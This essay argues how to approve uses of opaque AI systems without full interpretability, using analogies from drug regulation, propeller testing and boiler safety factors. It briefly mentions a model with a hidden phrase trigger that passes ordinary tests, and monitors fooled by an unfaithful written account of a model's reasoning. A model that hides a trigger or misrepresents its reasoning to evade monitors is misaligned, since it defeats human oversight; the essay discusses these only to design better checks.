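The company can narrow the range by finding the missing records or by assuming something about them. If it assumes that the missing cases failed as often as the recorded ones, the range shrinks to a single figure of 2 per cent. The records cannot show that assumption to be wrong, yet customers whose cases went badly may be the ones who left no record. A more cautious company might assume only that the missing cases failed at most five times as often as the recorded ones, which gives a range of 1.8 to 2.8 per cent and could be precise enough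 for its decision. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, criticises researchers who cannot get an exact answer about the population they care about and so report an exact answer about some other group. AI developers face the same temptation. A developer can state a model's score on a fixed set of test questions to one decimal place. The failure rate among actual customers is what matters for deployment, but the developer may know it only as a wide range.

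### A rule for deciding while several explanations remain

These examples share a structure that can be written as a rule. Let E be the evidence about an opaque system, and let C(E) be the set of internal organisations compatible with that evidence, which means all the ways the system might work inside that the evidence has not ruled out. For a proposed use, let H(m) be the harm that would follow if organisation m were the true one, and let L be the most harm that the decision-maker will accept. Under the strict version of the rule, the use is acceptable if

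H(m) ≤ L for every m in C(E)

Under the probabilistic version, it is acceptable if

P(H(m) > L | E) ≤ δ

where δ is a small probability that the decision-maker fixes beforehand.

Full interpretability is the special case in which only one internal organisation is compatible with what we know, counting organisations as the same if they differ only in ways that don't matter for safety. Full interpretability doesn't make a use acceptable, because that one organisation may be dangerous. It also isn't always necessary. Suppose a model's only power is to choose which of five approved greetings a website displays. Billions of internal organisations are compatible with what its owner knows, some of them perhaps malicious. But none can do worse than display the least suitable of the approved greetings, so the use passes the strict test without anyone inspecting the model's internals.

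The strict version requires C(E) to include the truth, and the gaps in biologists' tables of reactions show how that can fail. It also requires that the evidence is correct and still applies, and that the harm under every remaining organisation can be limited, usually by one argument that covers them all. It requires no probabilities, which is a great advantage when nobody has a sound basis for any. But ordinary testing almost never satisfies the strict version for a model with real power. A model that misbehaves only when it meets a particular phrase will pass every test that omits the phrase. To exclude that possibility, developers need another kind of constraint, such as a limit on what the model can affect or a proven limit on its computation.

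The probabilistic version is easier to satisfy, and the price is an assumption about how likely each organisation was to begin with. Take an invented model with three possible organisations. The first is harmless, the second is harmful and fails a certain test, and the third is harmful but passes it. Before the test, an analyst gives them probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent. The model passes, which eliminates the second, and the chance of harm becomes

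0.01 / (0.90 + 0.01) ≈ 1.1 per cent

If δ is 2 per cent, the analyst approves the use. A colleague who started with 81, 9 and 10 per cent gets about 11 per cent from the same test and refuses. Repeating the test won't settle their disagreement, because both remaining organisations pass it every time. They need evidence that could distinguish between those two, and even a limited look at the internals can help. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that partial insights can rule out hypotheses about why a model fails. They also hold that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, since alignment concerns what the model is optimising for. Both claims fit the rule. The greeting model's aims don't affect the harm it can do, but the harm from a model with broad powers depends heavily on its aims, so it is hard to judge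 such a model without evidence about them.

Another weakness of the probabilistic version is that it treats a 1 per cent chance of slightly too much harm the same as a 1 per cent chance of disaster. A decision-maker could instead weigh each outcome by its probability and maximise the expected benefit, but this requires even more confidence in the probabilities. Manski discusses two criteria that need no probabilities. Maximin chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad, so it resembles the strict rule. Minimax regret, which he prefers, compares each action with the best action available in each possible situation and chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest.

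Minimax regret can favour a limited release. Suppose that full deployment brings a benefit of 10 if the system is safe and a loss of 40 if it is not, and that refusing to deploy brings 0. If the developer deploys to a fraction f of users, the regret is 10(1 − f) when the system is safe and 40f when it isn't. The maximum regret is lowest when these are equal, at f = 0.2. Deploying to a fifth of users gives a maximum regret of 8, against 10 for refusing and 40 for deploying to everyone. Manski similarly concludes that a planner who is unsure which of two medical or social treatments is better should give each to some people. The argument works only if the harm grows in proportion to the number of users. If a single copy of a model could cause the whole loss, a small release would risk that loss while bringing only part of the benefit, and minimax regret would favour refusal.

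### When several checks fail together

Constraints rule out more when they are combined. If one piece of evidence leaves the organisations in C(E₁) and another leaves those in C(E₂), only organisations in both sets remain possible. Two weak constraints can therefore leave very few candidates if they exclude different ones. If no candidates remain, some of the evidence or one of the assumptions must be wrong. Manski uses this to detect false assumptions.

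Most safety checks are less decisive than that, because each of them sometimes misses what it is meant to catch. Suppose two checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses)

If two checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases and their failures are independent, only 1 per cent of dangerous cases get through both. If the second check misses exactly the cases that the first one misses, all 10 per cent get through. Two monitors that read the same written reasoning, for example, might both miss a dangerous case because the reasoning gives a false account. Without knowing how the failures are related, a developer can claim only that no more than 10 per cent get through. To claim 1 per cent, the developer has to test the second check on cases that the first has missed.

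Testing the checks for independence in pairs is not enough either. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases and are fully independent, 0.1 per cent of those cases will get past all three. But the checks can be independent in every pair and still let through 1 per cent, if any case that two of them miss is always missed by the third. Jonas and Kording found this problem in the microprocessor they studied. Most pairs of transistors had little or no correlation, which suggested that the transistors could be treated as independent. When the researchers looked at 64 transistors together, they found that this assumption "fails disastrously", because the chip's activity was strongly coordinated overall.

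### Can reliability stand in for understanding?

Some philosophers think that people can be justified in trusting an opaque system's outputs without knowing how it works. Juan Durán of Delft University of Technology and Nico Formanek developed this view, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), and Durán has since extended it to machine learning. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time.

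Durán requires an algorithm to have a tendency to get things right over a suitable range of cases, so a good track record alone is not enough. He looks for signs of this tendency in the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it and its acceptance by a competent community. He compares this with the way scientists come to trust a microscope, where the laws of optics, the user's skill and other scientists' judgement all contribute.

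Durán's warning example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They used about 1,850 photographs, and the network scored roughly 95 per cent. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, it scored 48 per cent, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its verdicts, because facial features alone are no grounds for calling a person a criminal. He adds that inspecting the network would not help, since a list of the facial measurements it used would show only how it reached its verdict. In a footnote, he acknowledges that a defender of explanation could reply that such a list would expose the lack of any scientifically relevant feature. That is a good reply, because inspection can reveal that a system gets its results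 in a way nobody should trust, even when it cannot show that the system is trustworthy.

Durán and Karin Jongsma brought the view to medicine in 2021. *Transparent AI (2021)*, a reply in the same journal, summarises their argument that tools for making a medical algorithm more transparent cannot fully remove its opacity, and that transparency is therefore not enough to make it trustworthy. Doctors already reason this way when they prescribe a drug based on trial results.

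In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three difficulties: how the various signs of reliability justify believing a particular output, whether anyone can establish that an artefact is reliable without considering its internal features, and opacity about errors. The second looks especially hard to avoid for AI. We trust microscopes partly because opticians know how lenses bend light, and nobody has a comparable theory of large language models. Smart, James and colleagues (2020) think most people already tacitly treat machine learning as reliabilists would, but in *Why reliabilism is not enough* they distinguish the justification of a belief from the moral justification of acting on it.

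Known constraints may offer firmer support than reliability alone. Carter argues that it is unsatisfying to be told that a black box is reliable without being told why, and that known constraints can partly explain its reliability. His example is neural networks built to respect physical laws. Some have hard constraints, which every output must satisfy, while others have soft constraints, where training only penalises violations. Only hard constraints rule out violations, because a network trained with a penalty can still break the rule, particularly on inputs unlike its training data.

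For deployment decisions, the weakness of reliabilism is that it only requires a system to be right most of the time. A system that is right in 99.9 per cent of cases still makes 1,000 mistakes in a million uses. That is an excellent record if each mistake is a mistranslated menu. If one of them could shut down a hospital, the average is of very little help in deciding whether to allow the use, and the decision-maker needs a limit on the worst case.

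## What does the use of drugs with unknown mechanisms show?

Doctors gave patients aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it relieved pain. They have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for more than fifty years and still don't agree on why it works. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used both drugs to argue against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. The drugs show that people can use something responsibly without knowing how it works. How far this supports using other opaque systems depends on what doctors did know about the drugs.

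### London's argument

Many critics of opaque AI expect a medical expert to justify advice by explaining what causes it to work, as a structural engineer can explain why a beam needs a certain thickness. London thinks this standard suits engineering, where people know the relevant causes well, but fits medicine badly. Knowledge of causes in medicine is patchy, and trial results are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

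London's best evidence is a list of treatments that harmed people even though a theory supported them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because the people taking them, who were at high risk of lung cancer, were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although someone had a reason to expect each of them to work.

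London concludes that developers should measure a medical AI system's accuracy on a specific task, compare it with the alternatives in trials that follow patients, and restrict the system to the task it was tested on. A hospital that picks a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand will miss more diagnoses, which harms its patients.

One of London's examples supports this view less than it first appears to. A neural network trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. London argues that the network predicted well who was likely to die under normal care, and would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needs care most. That is right, but the researchers found the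 problem because a more readable model, trained on the same data, had learned an explicit rule that asthma lowers risk. Without that model, they might not have known to distinguish predicting who will die under normal care from deciding who needs care most.

### Is explanation part of care?

Berman Chan, a philosopher at Lanzhou University, replied in 2023 that doctors owe patients explanations as well as reliable answers. A patient who hears an upsetting diagnosis may refuse to believe it unless the doctor can explain the reasoning behind it. Someone choosing between a longer life and a less painful one needs to know what a recommendation prioritizes, and someone with bad side effects is more likely to continue a treatment if they understand the reason for it. Chan would therefore let doctors rely on an opaque system only when they can confirm its answer independently or when the patient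 is so ill that there is little to lose.

Chan responds to the lithium example by arguing that a doctor who prescribes lithium still knows the main reasons for the decision. The doctor knows the diagnosis, how often the drug worked in trials and whether the trial participants resembled this patient. But a doctor who passes on an opaque system's recommendation may not know which facts about the patient led to it.

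This distinction is fair, but it leaves much of London's argument intact. None of the facts on Chan's list concerns lithium's mechanism. If researchers ran a trial comparing the treatments an AI system recommended with normal care, doctors would know who took part and how they fared, which is much of what they know about lithium. They still could not tell a patient why the system had recommended a particular treatment for them. That matters more in choosing a cancer treatment than in reading a routine scan.

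London had called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) object in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a blanket preference for accuracy may deserve the same name. Doctors often reject advice from a system they cannot understand, even after seeing it perform well, so an accurate tool may help few patients.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that doctors working alone are right in 80 per cent of cases. An opaque tool is right in 95 per cent, but doctors follow it only half the time, and a clearer tool is right in 90 per cent and doctors follow it nine times in ten. If they ignore each tool at random, then

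opaque tool: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875

clearer tool: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.89

The less accurate tool leads to more correct decisions. Different figures could reverse the result, and only a study of doctors using the tools can establish the real figures. London also wants trials that measure patient outcomes, and Hatherley and colleagues do not want to ban opaque systems, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

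### How many drugs have no known mechanism?

Drugs with unknown mechanisms may be less common than people who cite aspirin and lithium sometimes suggest. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) is the source of a widely repeated estimate that 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known primary target and up to 18 per cent have no well-defined mechanism. A target is the molecule, usually a protein, that a drug attaches to in order to produce its benefit. The researchers cited these figures in order to check them. They used software to predict the missing targets and found that earlier publications had already confirmed most of them. Only 13 drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still had unknown targets.

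A later and broader count, *A comprehensive map of molecular drug targets* (Santos, Ursu and colleagues, 2016), gives a higher figure. It lists 1,669 drugs, nearly all of them approved by the FDA, and identifies targets for 1,578, leaving 91, or about 5.5 per cent, without one. The team left a drug without a target when neither its official prescribing information nor the research literature established one, so about one in twenty is a reasonable estimate for drugs with no known target.

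The share of drugs that nobody fully understands must be much larger, because a drug's target is only the first step in how it works. The prescribing information for dronedarone, a heart-rhythm drug approved in 2009, described its mechanism as unknown. Santos and colleagues found a single target listed for it in one database, 18 possible targets in another and none in a third. The accepted target of antipsychotics is a receptor for the brain chemical dopamine, but these drugs also attach strongly to several other receptors, and researchers have not established whether those contribute to the benefit.

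Even for aspirin, the date when scientists explained how it works depends on how detailed an explanation has to be. In 1971 John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) dates the explanation to 1995, almost a century after the drug's discovery in 1897.

Researchers also disagree about how often a known target leads to a new drug. *How were new medicines discovered?* examined small-molecule drugs approved by the FDA between 1999 and 2008 that were the first to work in a new way. It traced 28 to tests that looked for a useful effect and 17 to work that began with a target. *The discovery of first-in-class drugs* covered the years to 2013, included large biological molecules such as antibodies, and credited 78 of 113 drugs to work that began with a target. Sadri's *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery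 Efficient?* looked at the origins of all approved drugs and found that tests against a chosen target had produced only 9.4 per cent of the small-molecule ones. The three results can all be right, because the periods, kinds of drug and definitions differ. Trial and error has clearly produced a large share of the medicines people take.

### What regulators require instead

*Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* explains that the FDA can approve a drug without knowing its mechanism if the drug is safe and has some benefit. The paper's example is metformin, a common diabetes drug whose mechanism is still partly unclear. Understanding the mechanism well still helps, and can shorten the middle stage of human testing.

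Since 1962, American law has required makers to demonstrate a drug's effectiveness in adequate and well-controlled studies. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison group given a placebo or the usual treatment. Apart from the treatment, the two groups should then differ only by chance, and statisticians can estimate how large such differences are likely to be. A large difference in outcome is therefore good evidence that the drug caused it.

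Regulators then restrict how doctors use the drug. The label lists the approved conditions and doses, the patients who must not take the drug (contraindications) and the medicines that interact with it. After approval, doctors and companies report suspected harms, and the regulator can add a warning, narrow the approved use or take the drug off the market. Each of these rules depends on knowing something about when the drug is dangerous, and three examples show how specific that knowledge can be.

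Lithium is poisonous at doses not far above those that help. In the late 1940s, American companies sold lithium chloride as a salt substitute to people with heart disease, who used it freely. Several died, and the FDA ordered companies to stop selling it in 1949. That same year, the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. The FDA approved it for mania in 1970, when doctors could routinely measure lithium levels in patients' blood.

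For long-term treatment, doctors now usually aim for a blood lithium level between 0.6 and 1.0 millimoles per litre, and signs of poisoning become more likely above about 1.5. British guidelines recommend a blood test every three months in the first year, along with regular kidney and thyroid checks. Because the kidneys remove lithium from the body, dehydration, ibuprofen and some blood-pressure drugs can raise its level. Doctors can't say how lithium steadies mood, but they know a good deal about how it poisons people and can detect the danger with blood tests before it becomes serious.

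General anaesthesia is an even older example. Surgeons have used it since 1846, and scientists still disagree about how it removes consciousness, although they have identified many of the proteins involved. In 2012, Daniel Bainbridge and colleagues combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. They found that deaths caused by anaesthesia alone fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 per million in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s.

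This fall in deaths did not come from a theory of consciousness. For safety, understanding how patients died was more useful than understanding how the drugs made them unconscious. Anaesthetists knew that patients often died from a lack of oxygen, and could watch for it. They also learned to measure doses precisely, and since the 1960s they have compared gases by the concentration at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts the skin. Training, equipment and drugs all improved. Anaesthetists later had devices that continuously measured the oxygen in a patient's blood and the carbon dioxide in their breath, but most of the fall came before those devices were common.

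The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 and withdrew it in late 1961, after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children were affected. In July 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, although nobody yet knew how it damaged an embryo. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, four weeks' worth at a time. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception. In 2010, Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and colleagues identified cereblon, the protein through which thalidomide causes the defects.

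The restrictions worked as a constraint in the sense used earlier, because the drug cannot deform an embryo that is never exposed to it, whichever protein is responsible. But this protection depends on enforcement, and doctors in Brazil, where many more people take thalidomide for leprosy, reported new cases of affected babies in the 2000s. Regulators in 1998 didn't know the mechanism, but they knew which exposure to prevent because thousands of families had already suffered from it. Someone assessing thalidomide in 1957 knew neither the mechanism nor which exposure to prevent.

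### When a plausible mechanism misled doctors

A drug can be dangerous even when its mechanism is understood. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people who had extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats by blocking the flow of sodium into heart cells. It seemed obvious that suppressing the beats would save lives, and doctors were already prescribing the drugs for that purpose.

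The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning under favourable conditions. The researchers first gave the drugs to each patient and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats as the theory predicted, but they more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo (3.5 per cent).

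The cardiologists' knowledge of the mechanism was correct but incomplete. They knew how the drugs acted on heart cells and had measured the effect on heart rhythm, but they had only assumed that a calmer rhythm would help patients live longer. Testing that assumption took a trial that counted deaths, because more detail about sodium channels could not have settled it.

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, is a more complicated case. Chemists had designed it to block COX-2, an enzyme involved in pain and inflammation, while sparing a related enzyme that protects the stomach. It caused fewer stomach problems, but in a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis, those taking it had four or five times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show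 whether that explained the difference.

In a later trial, researchers gave 2,586 people either rofecoxib or a placebo to see whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and other problems caused by clots affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

Rofecoxib shows that knowing a drug's target does not make the drug safe, but knowledge of its mechanism did give an early warning. In 1999 Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania reported that drugs of this type reduced a substance that discourages clotting but not another that promotes it. This finding did not show that rofecoxib caused heart attacks, but it was enough to justify a trial to test whether it did. Regulators who know the same mechanism can reach different decisions. Etoricoxib blocks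 the same enzyme, and Santos and colleagues noted in 2016 that more than 80 countries had approved it while the FDA had not, because of safety concerns.

The third case is TGN1412, an antibody that TeGenero developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by targeting CD28, a protein on the immune system's T cells. On 13 March 2006, doctors at a private research unit in London gave it to people for the first time. Six healthy men received the antibody and two received a placebo. The dose was 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of a dose that had not harmed monkeys. Staff started the infusions only about ten minutes apart, so all six men had received the drug before the first fell ill. Within about 90 minutes, their immune systems began releasing large amounts of inflammatory signals, and all six later had several organs fail. They survived after intensive care.

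Researchers later found that the monkeys used for testing lack CD28 on some of the types of T cell that reacted violently in people. The makers knew the drug's target, but their large safety margin did not protect people because it was based on tests in these monkeys.

After the disaster, an expert group set up by the British government recommended a new way to choose the first dose of a high-risk drug. The traditional method starts with the highest dose that does not harm animals and divides it by a safety factor. The new method starts with the smallest dose expected to have any effect in people, which researchers estimate from experiments on human cells and from how much of the target the drug would occupy. The dose of TGN1412 given in London would have occupied about 90 per cent of its target. European regulators adopted the new approach in 2007, and also told researchers to leave enough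 time between volunteers to see how the first one reacts.

Under these rules, researchers use their partial understanding of the mechanism to set a cautious dose limit, and the wait between dosing one volunteer and the next reduces the harm if they are wrong. When another company later tested the same antibody under a new name, it started at a thousandth of the London dose, and the volunteers did not have the same reaction.

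### Can a mechanism replace a trial?

In November 2025 the FDA proposed giving mechanisms a larger role in approving treatments for diseases too rare for an ordinary trial. Marty Makary, then head of the agency, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological medicines, set out this "plausible mechanism" pathway in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Their main example was a baby known as KJ, whose genetic mutation left him short of the liver enzyme CPS1. Doctors made a gene-editing treatment for his mutation. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*, the team had also shown that the treatment edited 42 per cent of liver cells in mice.

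The agency followed with draft guidance in February 2026. Its announcement lists the main requirements. A developer must identify the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the treatment acts on it or on something close to it in the chain of causes, confirm that the drug or edit reached its target, and compare treated patients against good records of how the disease develops without treatment. For traditional approval, patients must also improve in their health or on a biological measure already known to predict it.

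The guidance requires more than the word "plausible" suggests. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* (2026) notes that it creates no new route to approval and leaves the legal standards unchanged. Approval still requires a study, though BioSpace's *FDA’s Bespoke Pathway To Focus on Gene Editing and RNA-Based Treatments* reports that one well-controlled clinical study with supporting evidence can be enough.

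Knowing the mechanism is most useful as a substitute for trials when a developer extends a treatment to other mutations. Patients may have different errors in the same gene, and developers can redirect a gene editor from one error to another by changing a small part of the editor. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biologics centre until 2025, estimated that editing treatments for various liver conditions could be 99.9 per cent identical. Under the draft, developers can test several versions in a single trial and then rely on a well-supported mechanism to add versions for mutations that no trial participant had.

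A second draft from October, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), explains how this might work in practice. According to BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*, a developer would set limits on how much versions may vary, and one licence would cover the versions within those limits as long as their safety and activity were predictable. Beam Therapeutics is already testing a treatment designed to correct several of the mutations that cause phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that stops the body from properly breaking down part of the protein in food.

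Makary and Prasad left the agency in the spring of 2026, but their successors have continued the work. Both drafts are still non-binding as of early December. Comments on the October draft closed on 27 November. Comments on the agency's wider rare-disease initiative are due by 11 December, according to The Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026).

CAST is a reason to worry about this approach, since encainide and flecainide also hit their target. A small study would probably not have shown that they were harmful. At the death rates in CAST, we would expect one or two deaths among 20 patients taking the drugs for ten months and fewer than one among 20 patients not taking them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA's approach is much safer when the disease is severe and takes a predictable course, because even a few patients who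 do well then stand out.

The agency's approval in September 2026 of Fayuvi, a gene therapy for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, illustrates such a comparison. The inherited disease destroys children's mental abilities. FDA (2026) describes a study with no untreated group of its own, in which children kept or improved their cognitive abilities at an age when earlier, untreated patients had levelled off and declined. Such evidence can reveal a large benefit but can easily miss a rare or delayed harm. The FDA warns of a possible long-term risk if the therapy's genetic material inserts into the patient's DNA. Under the plausible mechanism framework, the agency would keep collecting safety data after approval and could withdraw a treatment that turned out worse than expected.

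The argument from a shared mechanism is also stronger than the cardiologists' argument, which relied on a guess about how one measurement affected survival. A developer who targets another mutation can point to patients who improved after an almost identical treatment, and has to defend only the small part that changed. That part determines where in the genome the editor cuts or rewrites, so a new version could still alter the wrong place.

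### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a scholar of law and technology, uses the term "intellectual debt" for what people take on when they use an answer now and put off finding out why it is right. For example, the mechanism of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is unknown, according to its leaflet. Zittrain would not refuse a life-saving drug for that reason, and thinks such debt can be well worth taking on. He worries about the debt accumulating, even when each unexplained product works well, and expects this to happen with machine learning.

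People cannot predict how an unexplained system will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Google's image-recognition system classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Zittrain also fears that companies satisfied with answers won't look for explanations, and that university researchers will struggle to find them because those companies hold much of the data they would need.

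His most distinctive point is that unexplained products become riskier as they interact. As more drugs with unknown mechanisms come into use, he argues, the number of tests needed to find harmful combinations grows exponentially. For n drugs, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

and the number of combinations of two or more is

2ⁿ − n − 1

The number of possible drug combinations grows much faster than the number of drugs. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while twenty drugs make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. The 1,669 drugs on Santos and colleagues' list make almost 1.4 million pairs, too many for anyone to run a trial of each. Zittrain notes that people often discover interactions only after a drug is on sale and patients come to harm.

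Terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug introduced in the United States in 1985, shows both the danger and a way to reduce it. It was safe for most people, but some who took it with certain antibiotics or antifungal medicines developed a dangerous heart rhythm, and some died. Researchers found that these medicines blocked the liver enzyme that normally breaks terfenadine down quickly, so the drug built up in the blood and interfered with an electrical channel in the heart. Its maker took it off the American market in 1998 and sold a safer drug, the substance the liver makes from terfenadine.

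Drug developers now routinely check which liver enzymes a new medicine depends on or blocks, and whether it affects that heart channel. These checks cover a few common routes to harm, so developers can anticipate many bad combinations without testing every pair or knowing how the medicine produces its benefit. Partial knowledge can therefore fill the most dangerous gaps in understanding, but it doesn't protect against interactions by routes nobody has thought to check.

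Simple programs can also interact badly. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new copy of an ordinary book about flies was on sale on Amazon for more than $1.7 million. Each day, one seller's program set its price at 99.83 per cent of a rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 127.059 per cent of the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 in every round, enough to take a $50 book past $1.7 million in 44 rounds.

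Anyone who saw both rules could have predicted the result with simple arithmetic. Zittrain expects thousands of interacting machine-learning systems to be far less predictable, because they have no short rules to inspect and one system's output may become another's training data. Drugs interact inside a patient, whose doctor can ask what else they are taking, whereas software may interact across companies that don't know they are connected. Zittrain therefore proposes a public "balance sheet" of where people rely on unexplained answers, and wants academics to have access to the data and algorithms behind widely used systems. After a failure, the balance sheet would help investigators find out which systems were connected, though it would not explain how any of them worked.

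## What does engineering ahead of theory show?

Engineers, like doctors, have often relied on things that nobody could explain. Builders improved the steam engine by trial and error while physicists separately worked out a theory of heat. Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) dates the joining of practice and theory to the 1850s. By then steam had driven mills and riverboats for decades, and bursting boilers had killed thousands. Aeroplane designers also lacked an adequate theory of the propeller, but they did far less harm because they had measured what they needed to know.

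### Measuring propellers instead of explaining them

In 1916 William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University began testing model propellers in a wind tunnel. Theories of the propeller existed, but none was accurate enough to design one from. Durand and Lesley described each propeller by five features: its pitch (how far it would advance in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood) relative to its diameter, the way the pitch changed along the blade, and the blade's width, outline and cross-section. They chose three values for the pitch and two for each of the other features, which gave

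3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 models

They measured each model's thrust and the power it absorbed at a range of speeds, then used a scaling rule to apply the results to full-sized propellers. Propellers of the same shape behave alike, to a good approximation, whenever V/(nD) is the same, where V is the speed of the air, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. Thrust is then proportional to n²D⁴. A propeller with three times the model's diameter, turning a third as fast, should therefore give (1/9) × 81 = 9 times the thrust at the same airspeed.

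In a 1979 article on these tests, the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti called the method parameter variation and argued that it lets engineers work without a useful theory. Engineers also use experiments to find out how far they can trust a theory they do have, as Vincenti discusses in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001).

The model propellers had pitch ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so a designer who wanted 0.8 could estimate its performance from the models on either side. That works because airflow usually changes gradually as the blade changes. The designer could not use the tests to estimate performance at a pitch ratio of 1.5, or for a propeller whose tips moved at nearly the speed of sound, where drag rises sharply in a way that low-speed tests cannot show.

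The scaling rule needed checking too. Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model*, compared models with five full-sized propellers on a real aeroplane. The efficiencies were close, but thrust and power were 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight. Designers could allow for this error once someone had measured it. Theory has improved much since then, but Simmons (2022), in *Efficient Variable-Pitch Propeller Aerodynamic Model Development for Vectored-Thrust eVTOL Aircraft*, still uses planned wind-tunnel tests to map how propellers for electric aircraft behave.

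### What a factor of safety covers

Engineers also leave a margin for what they don't know. A factor of safety is the load at which a part should fail, divided by the largest load its users may put on it. Steamboat boilers make a good example, because Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, give the dimensions of a typical one on the Mississippi and its tributaries. It was a cylinder 42 inches across, made of wrought iron a quarter of an inch thick. From 1852, American law allowed a working pressure of at most 110 pounds per square inch. The pull in the wall of such a cylinder is

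stress = pressure × radius / thickness = 110 × 21 / 0.25 = 9,240 pounds per square inch

Good wrought iron broke at roughly 50,000 pounds per square inch, but a seam with a single row of rivets was only a little over half as strong, say 28,000. The factor of safety was therefore about 28,000 / 9,240, or 3.

Suppose that the iron is a fifth weaker than its maker believes, rust has eaten a tenth of its thickness, and the crew runs the boiler at one and a half times the permitted pressure. Together these use up a factor of

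1.5 / (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.1

and the boiler holds. Its designer did not have to know which of these faults it would have, only that their combined effect would stay below 3.

Other faults have no such limit. If the water runs low, the fire heats the exposed iron until it glows. Iron that keeps only a fifth of its strength will burst at about 67 pounds per square inch, well below the legal limit. A crack that grows a little on every trip will eventually use up any fixed safety margin. The boiler also had two flues running through it, and the steam pressed on them from outside. A thin tube under outside pressure can buckle long before the metal reaches its breaking strength, so a large safety factor for the shell does not keep a flue from collapsing.

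### Boilers that burst for unknown reasons

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, treats these boilers as a warning for people who build software, a comparison she first drew at length in 1994. Engineers quickly learned how steam acted in the cylinder and how strong their materials were, but they understood little about how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion weakened it. In Leveson's account, attempts to add safety devices failed for that reason, and accidents fell rapidly only when engineers understood how steam was generated, well after the middle of the nineteenth century. By this comparison, software developers know how to make a powerful machine work but don't yet know all the ways it can fail.

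The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 steamboats that blew up on western rivers over the next three decades and 45 in the rest of the country. Langlois and colleagues cite an estimate of 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, but it was weak. It gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler, and their only income was a five-dollar fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852.

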